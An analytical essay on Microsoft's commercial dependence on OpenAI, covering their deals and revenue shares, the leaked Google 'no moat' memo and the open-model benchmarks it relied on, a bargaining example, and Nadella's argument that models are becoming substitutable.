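# Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, and whether large platforms still need frontier AI labs

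## What Microsoft and OpenAI supply to each other

Microsoft sells business software, the Windows operating system and cloud computing. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models behind it. The two companies have worked together since July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Much of Microsoft's AI product line now runs on OpenAI's models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI but does not control it.

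OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the few companies (Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others) that train the most capable AI models. Microsoft is a platform owner, with the cloud, software and customer accounts through which other companies' products reach users. Whether a platform owner needs a particular lab depends largely on whether the lab has a moat, a lasting advantage that protects its profits and that competitors cannot easily copy. If several labs can make equally good models, the platform owner can choose among them. But Microsoft and OpenAI exchange more than models, so Microsoft could stop needing OpenAI in one respect while still relying on it heavily in another.

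### Who owns which layer

An AI product rests on several layers of business. From the bottom up, these are chips and the data centres that hold them, the cloud service that rents out the machinery, the models, the applications that let people use the models, and the customers.

Microsoft is strong in computing infrastructure. It runs data centres around the world and fills them with chips that it buys, along with some that it designs. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported adding another gigawatt of capacity in a single quarter and said it expected to roughly double the total in two years. Its cloud service, Azure, runs on these data centres and includes Foundry, where developers pick a model and build software around it. OpenAI is mostly a customer for both data centre capacity and cloud services, which it rents from Microsoft and, more recently, from Microsoft's competitors.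 *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) lists a 2025 deal for OpenAI to run services on Google's cloud and a plan to use two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

OpenAI needs this machinery for training and inference. Training produces a model and costs a great deal before the model earns any revenue. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with the number of users. A lab without its own data centres therefore has to pay another company for the computing used to answer each request.

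OpenAI's strength is in models. It owns the GPT models, which Microsoft is licensed to use through 2032. Microsoft also trains its own models and offers other companies' models. Some of these alternatives are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt, so a cloud company can serve them from its own machines without needing a lab to run them.

Both companies sell applications. Microsoft has Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and its other office software, as well as GitHub Copilot for programmers and a consumer Copilot in its search engine, Bing. OpenAI has ChatGPT and a newer product called Frontier, which companies use to build and manage teams of AI agents. Microsoft reaches customers through a long-established sales force and a large network of partner firms. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, lists 43,000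 people in sales and marketing. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and also sells its models directly to businesses through its API, which lets a customer's own software call a model.

### Why Microsoft went outside for its models

In 2019 Microsoft already had data centres, software, customers and many machine-learning researchers. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the cofounder, about how far behind Google he thought the company was. Five years later, the court released a heavily redacted copy of the exchange, Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, in what Quartz identified as the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

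Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain when they seemed to be competing over game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with about 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Microsoft had the template for the model but took about six months to train it because Microsoft's infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that, so by Scott's count it had a year to put the model into production and move on to larger ones.

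He saw the results in Google's products. A question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked had jumped by ten percentage points on Google Search, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

Scott described a shortage of scale more than of talent. He thought Microsoft had very smart people in its search, vision and speech teams, but the core deep-learning groups inside those teams were very small and their ambitions had been held back. Even with more resources, they would need time to learn how to work at scale. A licence to somebody else's model would not have fixed that by itself. Microsoft also needed a demanding user to build large machines for, and Nadella seems to have seen the deal as a way to get both the model and the user. He replied the same day, copying Amy Hood, the chief financial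 officer, that the email explained why he wanted "to do this" and why the company would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

The exchange probably did less to start Microsoft's AI investment than Confino (2024) claims. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal and used Scott's email to justify it to the chief financial officer. Even so, the email is unusually direct evidence that fear of Google motivated Microsoft.

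The announcement came forty days later. Microsoft (2019) said the companies would jointly build AI supercomputing technology on Azure, OpenAI would move its services there, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for bringing its technology to market. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. It said it needed a lot of capital for computing and had chosen to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, because building a product, the obvious way to raise money, would have meant changing its focus. At the time, OpenAI described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to master a field to world-expert level, and to master more fields than any one human.

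Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI was not an obviously good bet in 2019. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) presented the benefit to Microsoft as a prominent new cloud customer. Bill Gates was sceptical, mostly because OpenAI was a nonprofit, and warned that Microsoft would burn the billion, according to Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI*.

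The plan in 2019 was for OpenAI to make the technology and for Microsoft to do most of the selling. But OpenAI began selling model access to developers in 2020, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, the kind of product it had hoped to avoid building, which brought it millions of customers of its own.

### Where a customer's payment goes

Suppose a business spends $100 on Azure to use a GPT model in its own software. Microsoft bills the business, runs the model in its data centres and pays for the computing. Until April 2026 it also owed OpenAI a share of the revenue. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reproduces reporting by The Verge that the share was 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, gives roughly the same percentage and applies it to Bing as well. At 20%, OpenAI received $20 and Microsoft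 kept $80 before computing costs.

Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, so it keeps the whole $100. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as what OpenAI gave up to end Microsoft's exclusive right to resell the models.

If customers spend the same $100 on ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI collects the money and owes Microsoft a share. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts that share at 20%, or $20. These payments run through 2030, up to a total cap. OpenAI must also pay for inference, and that money goes to Microsoft too when the requests run on Azure. If OpenAI serves the subscriber from Google's or Amazon's data centres instead, Microsoft doesn't receive the inference payments. It should still get the $20, since the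 reported formula is a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, wherever the computing happens.

The April change altered both companies' incentives. Under the old terms, OpenAI received $20 from a $100 Azure sale and paid none of the computing cost. From a $100 sale of its own, it kept $80 minus the cost of inference. On paper, it therefore earned more from the Azure sale whenever inference cost more than $60. OpenAI now receives nothing directly from an Azure sale, so it has a much stronger reason to win the customer itself.

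### Four ways of depending on OpenAI

In the risk section of its annual report, Microsoft warns that its AI strategy depends in part on outside companies that supply models, many of which compete with it and some of which are significant Azure customers. The passage doesn't name these companies, but OpenAI fits every part of the description, and Microsoft also holds a large stake in it. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI therefore takes four forms, and a change that weakens one can leave the others unchanged or even make them worse.

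People usually take Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI to mean dependence on its models. This dependence is stronger the less willing Copilot and Azure customers are to accept another model in place of GPT. In the risk section of its filing, Microsoft says that losing access to partners' technology could make its AI products less competitive, but elsewhere it says that its research and product development are not materially dependent on any single licence or agreement. Both statements can be true if Microsoft can replace a partner's models at a bearable cost, and it has been working to make that possible. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, notes that Anthropic's Claude was by then available in Microsoft 365. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that it would offer models from the French company Mistral to customers who want strict control over where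 their AI runs. Offering an alternative is easier than moving millions of users onto it. The filing's general statement about licences is weak evidence that Microsoft could easily replace OpenAI's models.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer for computing. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts OpenAI's contribution at $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, in the quarter to September 2026. The Information, as cited by Windows Central, estimates that most of what Microsoft earned from the partnership between 2023 and 2025 was server rent. Better models from other labs would not reduce this dependence and could well make it more dangerous. If cheap substitutes took away ChatGPT's subscribers, Microsoft would have more models to choose from, but OpenAI would be less able to pay for computing. Microsoft is building data centres ahead of the revenue that should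 pay for them, and it warns shareholders that partners may use Azure later or less than expected, or not at all.

OpenAI is also *an investment*. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company by October 2025, when a restructuring left it with a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, by Nolan's account. Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call that month that it had "roughly 10Xed" its money. Most of that gain exists on paper. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor books its share of a company's profits and losses as its own, and in June 2026 it carried all its equity-method investments at $12.0 billion. Its investments in OpenAI lowered Microsoft's reported income by $4.8 billion in the 2025 financial year and raised it by $6.5 billion in 2026, mainly through a one-off gain from the restructuring. The stake does not give Microsoft control of OpenAI, because a nonprofit,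 the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company. Microsoft tells shareholders that it has limited ability to control or influence the companies it has such arrangements with.

Finally, OpenAI is *a rival for the same customers*. For three years Microsoft was the only cloud provider allowed to sell OpenAI's models to other businesses. Businesses still bought more access directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft over that time, Muppidi and Holmes reported in The Information. Most of these buyers were the kind Microsoft's sales force exists to reach, which counts against the idea that whoever has the customer accounts also gets the sale. The overlap has grown since. OpenAI's Frontier is aimed at the corporate customers Microsoft wants for its own agents, and Foley notes that Amazon's cloud is Frontier's exclusive outside distributor.

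Microsoft and OpenAI compete for customers, but their other three ties reduce Microsoft's loss when OpenAI wins one. When a company switches from Copilot to ChatGPT, Microsoft loses a subscription but receives a fifth of the revenue from the new one until the cap is reached. It may also earn fees for hosting ChatGPT, and it owns part of OpenAI. Microsoft gets none of these benefits when a company switches to Google's Gemini.

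## The leaked Google memo and what it implies for a platform partner

Microsoft depends on OpenAI's models only as long as it can't get equally good ones elsewhere. In the spring of 2023, a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that equally good models would soon be free. The memo was about Google's own problems, but its reasoning also applies to other companies that sell models and, less directly, to companies that buy them.

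### One employee's opinion

Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. They reported that he posted it on an internal Google system in early April and that colleagues shared it thousands of times over the following weeks. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server and had let them republish it. They said they had verified that it was genuine.

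They also stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion, not Google's. Google's spokesperson did not comment on the content, and chief executive Sundar Pichai had recently told investors that a decade of AI work had positioned the company well. The timeline at the end of the memo was less than three weeks out of date when the text was published. It runs to 15 April, so Sernau either kept adding to the document or posted it a little later than reporters heard.

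The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) lists several kinds of moat, including a size advantage that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry for competitors, and a well-known brand. Sernau wrote mostly about the cost of entry and technical secrets, and said almost nothing about brands, sales staff or existing customers, where Microsoft is strongest.

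### Why Sernau expected free models to win

Sernau's account starts with LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and gave the trained parameters, or weights, only to researchers who applied. Within about a week, somebody leaked them. LLaMA had not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, but Sernau considered it the first really capable model that outside developers had obtained.

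They could then adapt it cheaply. Sernau was most impressed by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that researchers at Microsoft had invented. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and may change every number, so each adapted version is as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) left the original numbers alone and learned a small correction to them.

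A full correction to a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns would need *d* × *k* numbers, as many as *W* itself. Hu and colleagues instead trained two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, whose product *BA* has the same shape as *W*. For an input *x*, the adapted layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*.

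The rank *r* can be very small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. With *r* = 4, *A* and *B* together have about 98,000, roughly 1,500 times fewer. The researchers could also leave most of the model's matrices uncorrected, and they calculate that the file storing a GPT-3 adaptation shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They hypothesize that adapting a well-trained model to a task takes a much simpler change than one would expect from the model's size.

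Once training ends, an operator can add *BA* into *W*, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. To switch tasks, the operator subtracts *BA* and adds a different correction. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the 350-gigabyte original, instead of 35 terabytes. LoRA lowers the cost of adapting a good model but not of training one, so the open-source progress Sernau described depended on the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights.

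Sernau then argued that improvements accumulate. One developer can teach a model to follow instructions, and others can add dialogue, reasoning or tool use. Each update has a low rank, but their sum can have a higher one. He concluded that volunteers could keep a model up to date indefinitely, while a company that trained a new giant model from scratch would lose every improvement made to the old one.

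Low-rank corrections can add up to a full-rank one, but it takes a lot of them. In a matrix with 12,288 rows, at least 3,072 corrections of rank 4 would have to accumulate before their sum reached full rank, and a later one might well damage what an earlier one had added. Sernau cited no experiment on this, and his own examples don't show much stacking of weights. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, three of the best-known chatbots in his timeline, each started again from Meta's LLaMA, so their developers were building mostly on one another's recipes and training data.

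A LoRA update cost about $100 and took less than a day, and Sernau expected many quick improvements to a small model to overtake slow improvements to a large one. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He granted that Google's models still held a slight edge in quality, but he thought the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT.

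Sernau argued that customers would not pay for a model with usage restrictions if a comparable one was free and unrestricted. He thought this had already happened with image generators, where Stable Diffusion, an open model, attracted marketplaces, interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E did not. He also argued that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

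### What the parity tests measured

The claim about willingness to pay stands or falls with the claim about quality, and for that Sernau relied mainly on three chatbots.

He took Vicuna as the point where an open model matched Bard, Google's own chatbot. Students and faculty at several universities made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training at $300. Training took eight graphics processors one day, or 192 processor-hours, compared with 135,000 for LLaMA itself. The team then had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna received 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

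Sernau reproduced a chart of these results. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) gives the values as 68% for LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca, 92% for Vicuna, 93% for Bard and 100% for ChatGPT. The 92% makes the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT look smaller than it was. LLaMA got 68% without any training in how to answer a question, so only the top third of the scale separated the models, and Vicuna had covered three quarters of that. The chart also mixes comparisons, because only Vicuna was compared directly with ChatGPT. The other models' figures match their scores against Vicuna, scaled down to fit.

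LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific", warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or maths, and said that Vicuna was weak at maths and reasoning. Sernau also called the evaluation method suspect. A test with eighty questions and one AI judge could show that $300 buys a large improvement in ordinary chat, but it could show little about the harder work that a business might pay for.

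*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) is better evidence because it used human judges. Training cost less than $100. About 100 paid raters compared pairs of answers to 180 queries that real users had posted online, without knowing which model had written which. In more than half of the cases, they preferred Koala to ChatGPT or called it a tie. Sernau's heading said that real humans couldn't tell the difference, which is too strong, since the raters may have preferred ChatGPT almost half the time. A bigger problem is that the study removed every coding prompt because the raters could not judge the answers reliably. That was sensible for the experiment, but it excluded a kind of task where a customer soon finds out whether the answer works.

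Open Assistant came closest to ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, trained a model on conversations that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated. In head-to-head comparisons, people chose its answers 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.7%. With 7,042 comparisons from 348 submissions, chance alone probably doesn't explain much of that result. These percentages exclude ties, which made up only 16.4% of all comparisons, so people usually did prefer one answer.

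Sernau listed this under reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rank a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. But the project's models of that kind were still in development, and the model that scored 48.3% had learned only from example conversations. Although people liked its answers about as much as ChatGPT's, a model of the same family, built on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, did far worse than ChatGPT on automatic tests reported in a later version of the paper. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs, it scored 0.10 and ChatGPT 0.72.

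Reported results improved further within weeks of the leak. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) combined LoRA with a compressed version of the base model, and the resulting model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark after 24 hours of training on one GPU. But the paper also concludes that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy.

LLaMA's licence also created a legal problem, which matters more to Microsoft than to a hobbyist. It did not allow commercial use, and models derived from LLaMA inherited the restriction. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) states that the model is for academic research only, and LMSYS released Vicuna on similar terms. Sernau saw this as an advantage for open developers, since nobody was likely to sue individuals, but a company the size of Microsoft did not have that protection. Of his three main examples, only Open Assistant had a version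 that a company could plausibly have sold, because it was built on Pythia, which has a permissive licence.

### The first replies

Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, called the memo the most interesting writing on the subject he had seen in a while. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they asked, but they saved their reasons for a separate article for subscribers. Their disagreement shows that the memo did not reflect a consensus, but without their reasons it doesn't help readers decide who was right.

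Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, responded to the memo in an interview with The Verge that July. According to Roth, in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real*, he believed the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He pointed to Google and DeepMind's past breakthroughs and said he would bet on them to make the next ones. Anyone in his job would have said the same, but it is a real counter-argument, because a lab that keeps inventing new things can stay ahead even if others copy each one quickly.

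Later events have gone somewhat against both men. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he gave up the post in August 2026 to become chairman, while Google struggled to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both labs sell access to closed models, and Sernau had told his colleagues that OpenAI didn't matter. But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving at the same time with several colleagues to start a company, which fits Sernau's warning about employees taking know-how with them when they leave.

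The reply to Sernau with the most evidence behind it came from people who had helped supply his own evidence. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cites the memo and tests the thinking behind it. All five people who wrote the Koala post worked on the study. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) of ChatGPT's output, then evaluated them with human raters and standard tests.

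The raters were as generous as before, judging about 70% of the best imitators' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The results on standard tests were very different. On Natural Questions, which measures factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20. After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, LLaMA's score fell to 15. Training on more conversations didn't help on any of the benchmarks tested, but starting from a larger base model did.

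Gudibande and colleagues attributed the mismatch to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, and the imitator with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT, including its confident tone, and crowd workers without expert knowledge missed the errors. They concluded that companies with a lead in data, computing or algorithms are best placed to keep a competitive advantage.

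This seriously weakens Sernau's step from cheap fine-tuning to parity, but it weakens the conclusion less. Gudibande and colleagues tried only fairly simple ways of imitating, and they note that ChatGPT's training data may have included some of the test material. They also say that if two companies have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's style. The conclusion therefore depends on whether free base models catch up, which is a separate empirical question.

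Training the 13-billion-parameter model only on questions like those in the test raised its score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31. Copying one of ChatGPT's skills worked quite well, even though copying all of them had not. That is good news for a platform owner, because much of what an office assistant does is narrow and repetitive, such as summarising a meeting or drafting a routine reply. A company that knows which tasks its customers repeat could replace an expensive model on those tasks long before it could replace the model altogether.

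### From Google's problem to Microsoft's opportunity

Sernau never mentioned Microsoft, but his passage about owning the ecosystem is relevant to it. He thought Meta was the one clear winner from the leak of its LLaMA model, because developers around the world were improving its architecture for free and Meta could put their work straight into its products. He compared this with Chrome and Android, the open-source browser and phone software through which Google influences what other developers build. He advised Google to do the same with AI by publishing the weights of some of its smaller models.

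He did not work out what this implies for Microsoft. If he was right that anyone can adapt a good model cheaply, good models stop being scarce, and a company can't charge much for access to one. Customers still want AI inside the software that holds their email and documents, and they still need machines to run it and a supplier responsible for security and billing. A company that already provides all of these, as Microsoft does, can use whichever model is good and cheap, as Meta could with the LLaMA variants. So if models become interchangeable, more of the profit should go to Microsoft and less to OpenAI.

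That inference is reasonable, but the passage only partly supports it. Meta owned both the architecture and the products, while Microsoft would own only the products. Sernau also described the reward for owning an ecosystem as influence over other developers, but he didn't show that this influence leads to profit. His point about paying for restricted products applies to Copilot as much as to ChatGPT. He was also excited that people were running language models on a Pixel phone and a MacBook, and Microsoft earns no Azure revenue when a customer's own laptop handles a request.

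In 2023, The Next Platform, a trade publication, drew the opposite conclusion about Microsoft, grouping it with OpenAI among the incumbents that a flood of open models would hurt. This made sense then, because Microsoft had the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models in the cloud, and that right would be worth much less if a rival could offer equally good models for free. If the memo's prediction came true, Microsoft would benefit as a buyer of models but lose as a reseller of them, as OpenAI's cloud provider and as one of its owners.

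### A bargaining example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a good substitute is worth to a platform owner. Suppose a platform and a lab can earn 100 together. Each has an outside option, which is what it would get if the deal ended. The platform could sell its products with other models inside, and the lab could sell directly to customers and rent computing power from someone else. Assume that each gets the value of its outside option, since neither would accept less, and that they split the rest equally.

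In this example, a platform would get 20 on its own, a lab would get 40, and the two would get 100 together. The surplus from staying together is 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, and each side takes half, so the platform ends up with 40 and the lab with 60.

If other good models appear and the platform could earn 50 without this lab, the surplus falls to 10. The platform then gets 55 and the lab gets 45. The platform gains 15 even if it keeps using the lab's model in every product, because a believable threat to switch is enough. In general, each point added to a side's outside option shifts half a point of the joint value to that side.

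The lab can improve its position in the same way. If it can also use other clouds, what it could get without the deal might rise from 40 to 50. The surplus is then zero, because each side gets 50 whether or not the deal continues, and only the trouble of moving would keep them together. OpenAI's agreements to use Google's and Amazon's computing push in this direction. Sernau was thinking about open-source rivals and had no reason to consider these agreements.

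| Situation | Joint value | Platform's outside option | Lab's outside option | Platform gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Good substitute models | 100 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Good substitutes, and the lab can use other clouds | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Competition also cuts prices | 70 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The last row is closer to what Sernau predicted. If everyone can get good models, so can the platform's competitors, and customers can demand lower prices from all of them. Suppose the joint value drops to 70, the platform's option is 30 because its rivals have the same substitutes, and the lab's option falls to 20. The platform's share rises from 40% to 57%, but it still gets 40, as it did at the start.

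Microsoft's position is more awkward than that of the platform in the table because it owns part of the lab. If we crudely treat its 27% stake from the 2025 restructuring as a claim on 27% of whatever the lab gets, Microsoft's total in the first row is 40 plus about 16, or 56. Good substitutes alone would raise that to 67, a gain of 11 rather than the 15 it would gain without the stake. In the last row, where prices also fall, its total is only 48, so Microsoft would be worse off than when it depended on the lab, even with the larger share of the partnership's earnings.

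## The case that models are now interchangeable parts

Good substitutes would give Microsoft more bargaining power with OpenAI, and Satya Nadella says Microsoft already has them. On the July 2026 earnings call, he told investors that Microsoft was building a system in which "the harness, context, memory, and action space" are separate from any one family of models. He said this lowers costs and keeps customers' software running if a supplier drops out, "because every model is substitutable".

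The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and permissions. Context is whatever the model reads to handle a request, such as an email thread or a customer's record. Memory is what the system keeps from earlier sessions, and the action space is the list of things the model may do, like changing a spreadsheet or issuing a refund. An agent that checks suppliers' invoices might, over a year, accumulate notes on which suppliers tend to overcharge. If the company keeps those notes in its own database, another lab's model can read them immediately, but if they exist only in the weights of a fine-tuned GPT model, the company loses them when it switches models.

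A model is substitutable when a company can replace it without losing much quality or doing much extra work. Keeping the four layers separate reduces the work but not the loss of quality, which depends on how good the other labs' models are.

### How Nadella's claim has changed

Nadella was making a version of this argument well before the July call. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI models "are getting commoditized"* covers a podcast in which he said companies should focus on full systems and successful products, because models alone were not enough. A commodity is a product that buyers choose on price because every seller's version is about the same. He also called OpenAI a product company that happened to have fantastic models "at this point". This is partly bad news for Microsoft, because if the value is in products, a business like ChatGPT can survive cheap models, and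 ChatGPT competes with Copilot.

In November 2025 Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would be proved wrong if one model had by far the widest use, saw all the data and kept learning from it. He said that would be "game-set-match", according to Albergotti (2025) in *Today’s AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0*, but he thought it very unlikely. In a passage from the same interview reproduced in Parekh's *AI*, Nadella argued that whoever holds the data can take a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model, and train it further. He granted that "the argument can be made both ways". Closed labs don't hand out their checkpoints, so most companies could do this only if a good open-weight model exists.

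By June 2026 Nadella was addressing business customers directly, in a more political tone. Battelle's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) quotes an essay in which he warned against ceding value to "a few models that eat everything they see". According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026), his remedy was that companies should be able to replace a "generalist" model and keep the "company veteran" expertise they have built around it.

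In September, Nadella said on the All-In podcast that companies should write their own evaluations and then swap the underlying model, according to a Chinese account of the interview (林, 2026, *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*). If the results collapse, he said, the company is locked in. He also compared closed models to Windows and SQL Server, and open models to their free rivals Linux and MySQL, and he welcomed the limit that open models place on closed ones.

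That comparison is more favorable to the labs than it sounds. Decades after Linux and MySQL appeared, Microsoft still makes money from Windows and SQL Server, and revenue in its on-premises server business was roughly unchanged in the June 2026 quarter from a year earlier. If the parallel holds, free models will limit OpenAI's prices but won't ruin the company. Microsoft also makes money by hosting free software. Its revenue from PostgreSQL, an open-source database it offers on Azure, rose 55% in the same quarter, and it would presumably like to earn money from open models in the same way.

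In December, Nadella (2026) made a different claim in his latest version, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*. He wrote that a better model now adds little for many well-defined business tasks: "Tasks are getting saturated." A company doesn't need a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis to automate a routine workflow, and processing a trade claim doesn't become harder each time a lab releases a new model. He borrowed the reasoning from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that people should search for information only as long as one more search is worth its cost. Nadella thinks companies should buy intelligence the same way.

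This argument is stronger than the one about commodities. If one lab pulled far ahead, models would no longer be commodities, but today's cheap models would still do many routine tasks well. But the argument covers only those tasks. Nadella still recommends frontier models for difficult work and unusual cases, so by his own account Microsoft needs access to at least one very good model.

In an October interview, Nadella said AI was "not an industry where your initial success means anything". Neely (2026), who summarises the interview in *The case for coming second*, points out that doubting the labs also suits Microsoft, though the doubts may still be justified.

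### Why a platform owner wants cheap models

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur who had worked on Excel at Microsoft, explained the commercial motive in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*. A complement is a product that people buy along with another, such as petrol with cars. When the price of a complement falls, demand for the other product rises. Spolsky concluded that smart companies try to turn their products' complements into commodities.

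Models are a complement to Microsoft's software. Suppose a customer pays $30 a month for an assistant in Word and Excel, and the model behind it costs Microsoft $12. If competition among labs cuts that to $3, Microsoft can keep the extra $9 or lower its price and sell to more people. Microsoft gains either way, as long as its own product doesn't become a commodity too.

One of Spolsky's examples was Microsoft. IBM built its personal computer from off-the-shelf parts and licensed an operating system from Microsoft without insisting on exclusive rights. Microsoft then sold the system to every company that made compatible computers. The computers became cheap, and each one needed a copy of Microsoft's software. IBM had the brand, the sales force and the corporate customers, but it lost most of the profit to the supplier of a single part because that part was hard to replace. In AI, Microsoft's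 position is closer to IBM's, and OpenAI is the supplier.

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that whether inventors lose out to imitators depends largely on how easily competitors can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. The British company EMI brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973 and had lost its lead within six years. Competitors such as General Electric could copy the machine, and they already had the staff to sell it to hospitals, train the users and repair it. Teece also distinguished generic assets, which anyone can hire, from specialised ones that a competitor would struggle to obtain.

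In AI, Microsoft's specialised assets could be distribution, customer data, security and billing. Billing is the weakest, since OpenAI can also bill customers. Data and security are stronger. Ojha sums up Nadella's case in *Satya's Convenient Truth* by writing that however clever a lab's best model is, "it does not know your company". Microsoft's software already holds many companies' email and documents, along with the rules about which employees may open which files. Microsoft reported in July that Agent 365, its system for controlling what AI agents may do, had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after launch, and that Purview, its compliance tool, had audited over 50 billion Copilot interactions. A bank that wanted to move its agents elsewhere would have to rebuild those controls and persuade its auditors to accept them.

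Teece's reasoning favours Microsoft only if competitors can copy models easily but cannot copy Microsoft's assets. The evidence on copying models is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that a cheap model trained to imitate ChatGPT could learn one of its skills quite well but not all of them, which fits the saturation argument better than the commodity argument.

Investors have also doubted Microsoft's assets. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's shares fell about 34% in the five months after their October 2025 peak, during a selloff of software stocks that followed the arrival of AI coding agents. Many investors thought businesses with such agents would no longer buy AI from software vendors. An agent that can build a company's tools, or operate Microsoft's tools from outside, makes the harness, rather than the model, the replaceable part.

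### How routing cuts the bill

Model routing automatically sends each request to one of several models. Nadella recommends that a company first run its task on the strongest model available and save the traces, which are records of what the model did at each step. The company then writes tests for the business result it wants, such as a correctly settled claim. Next it tries smaller models, tuning them on the traces if necessary, and keeps those that pass.

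In daily use, a router estimates how hard each request is, then sends routine ones to a small model and difficult ones to a frontier model. Nadella describes using "decision engines" to make this estimate. These are small classifiers that pick from a fixed set of options in milliseconds and cost far less to run than a language model. The company logs the results and adjusts the settings. When a lab releases a new model, the company runs the same tests on it and changes the router if the new model does better or costs less.

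Unilever did much of this with Microsoft's engineers for a system that processes trade claims. It started with a frontier model, built a benchmark, collected claims and traces, and then tuned open-weight models until they achieved comparable results on the benchmark "at a fraction of the cost". Nadella gives no figures, but this is his best example, because Unilever stopped using the frontier model for a job that matters to it.

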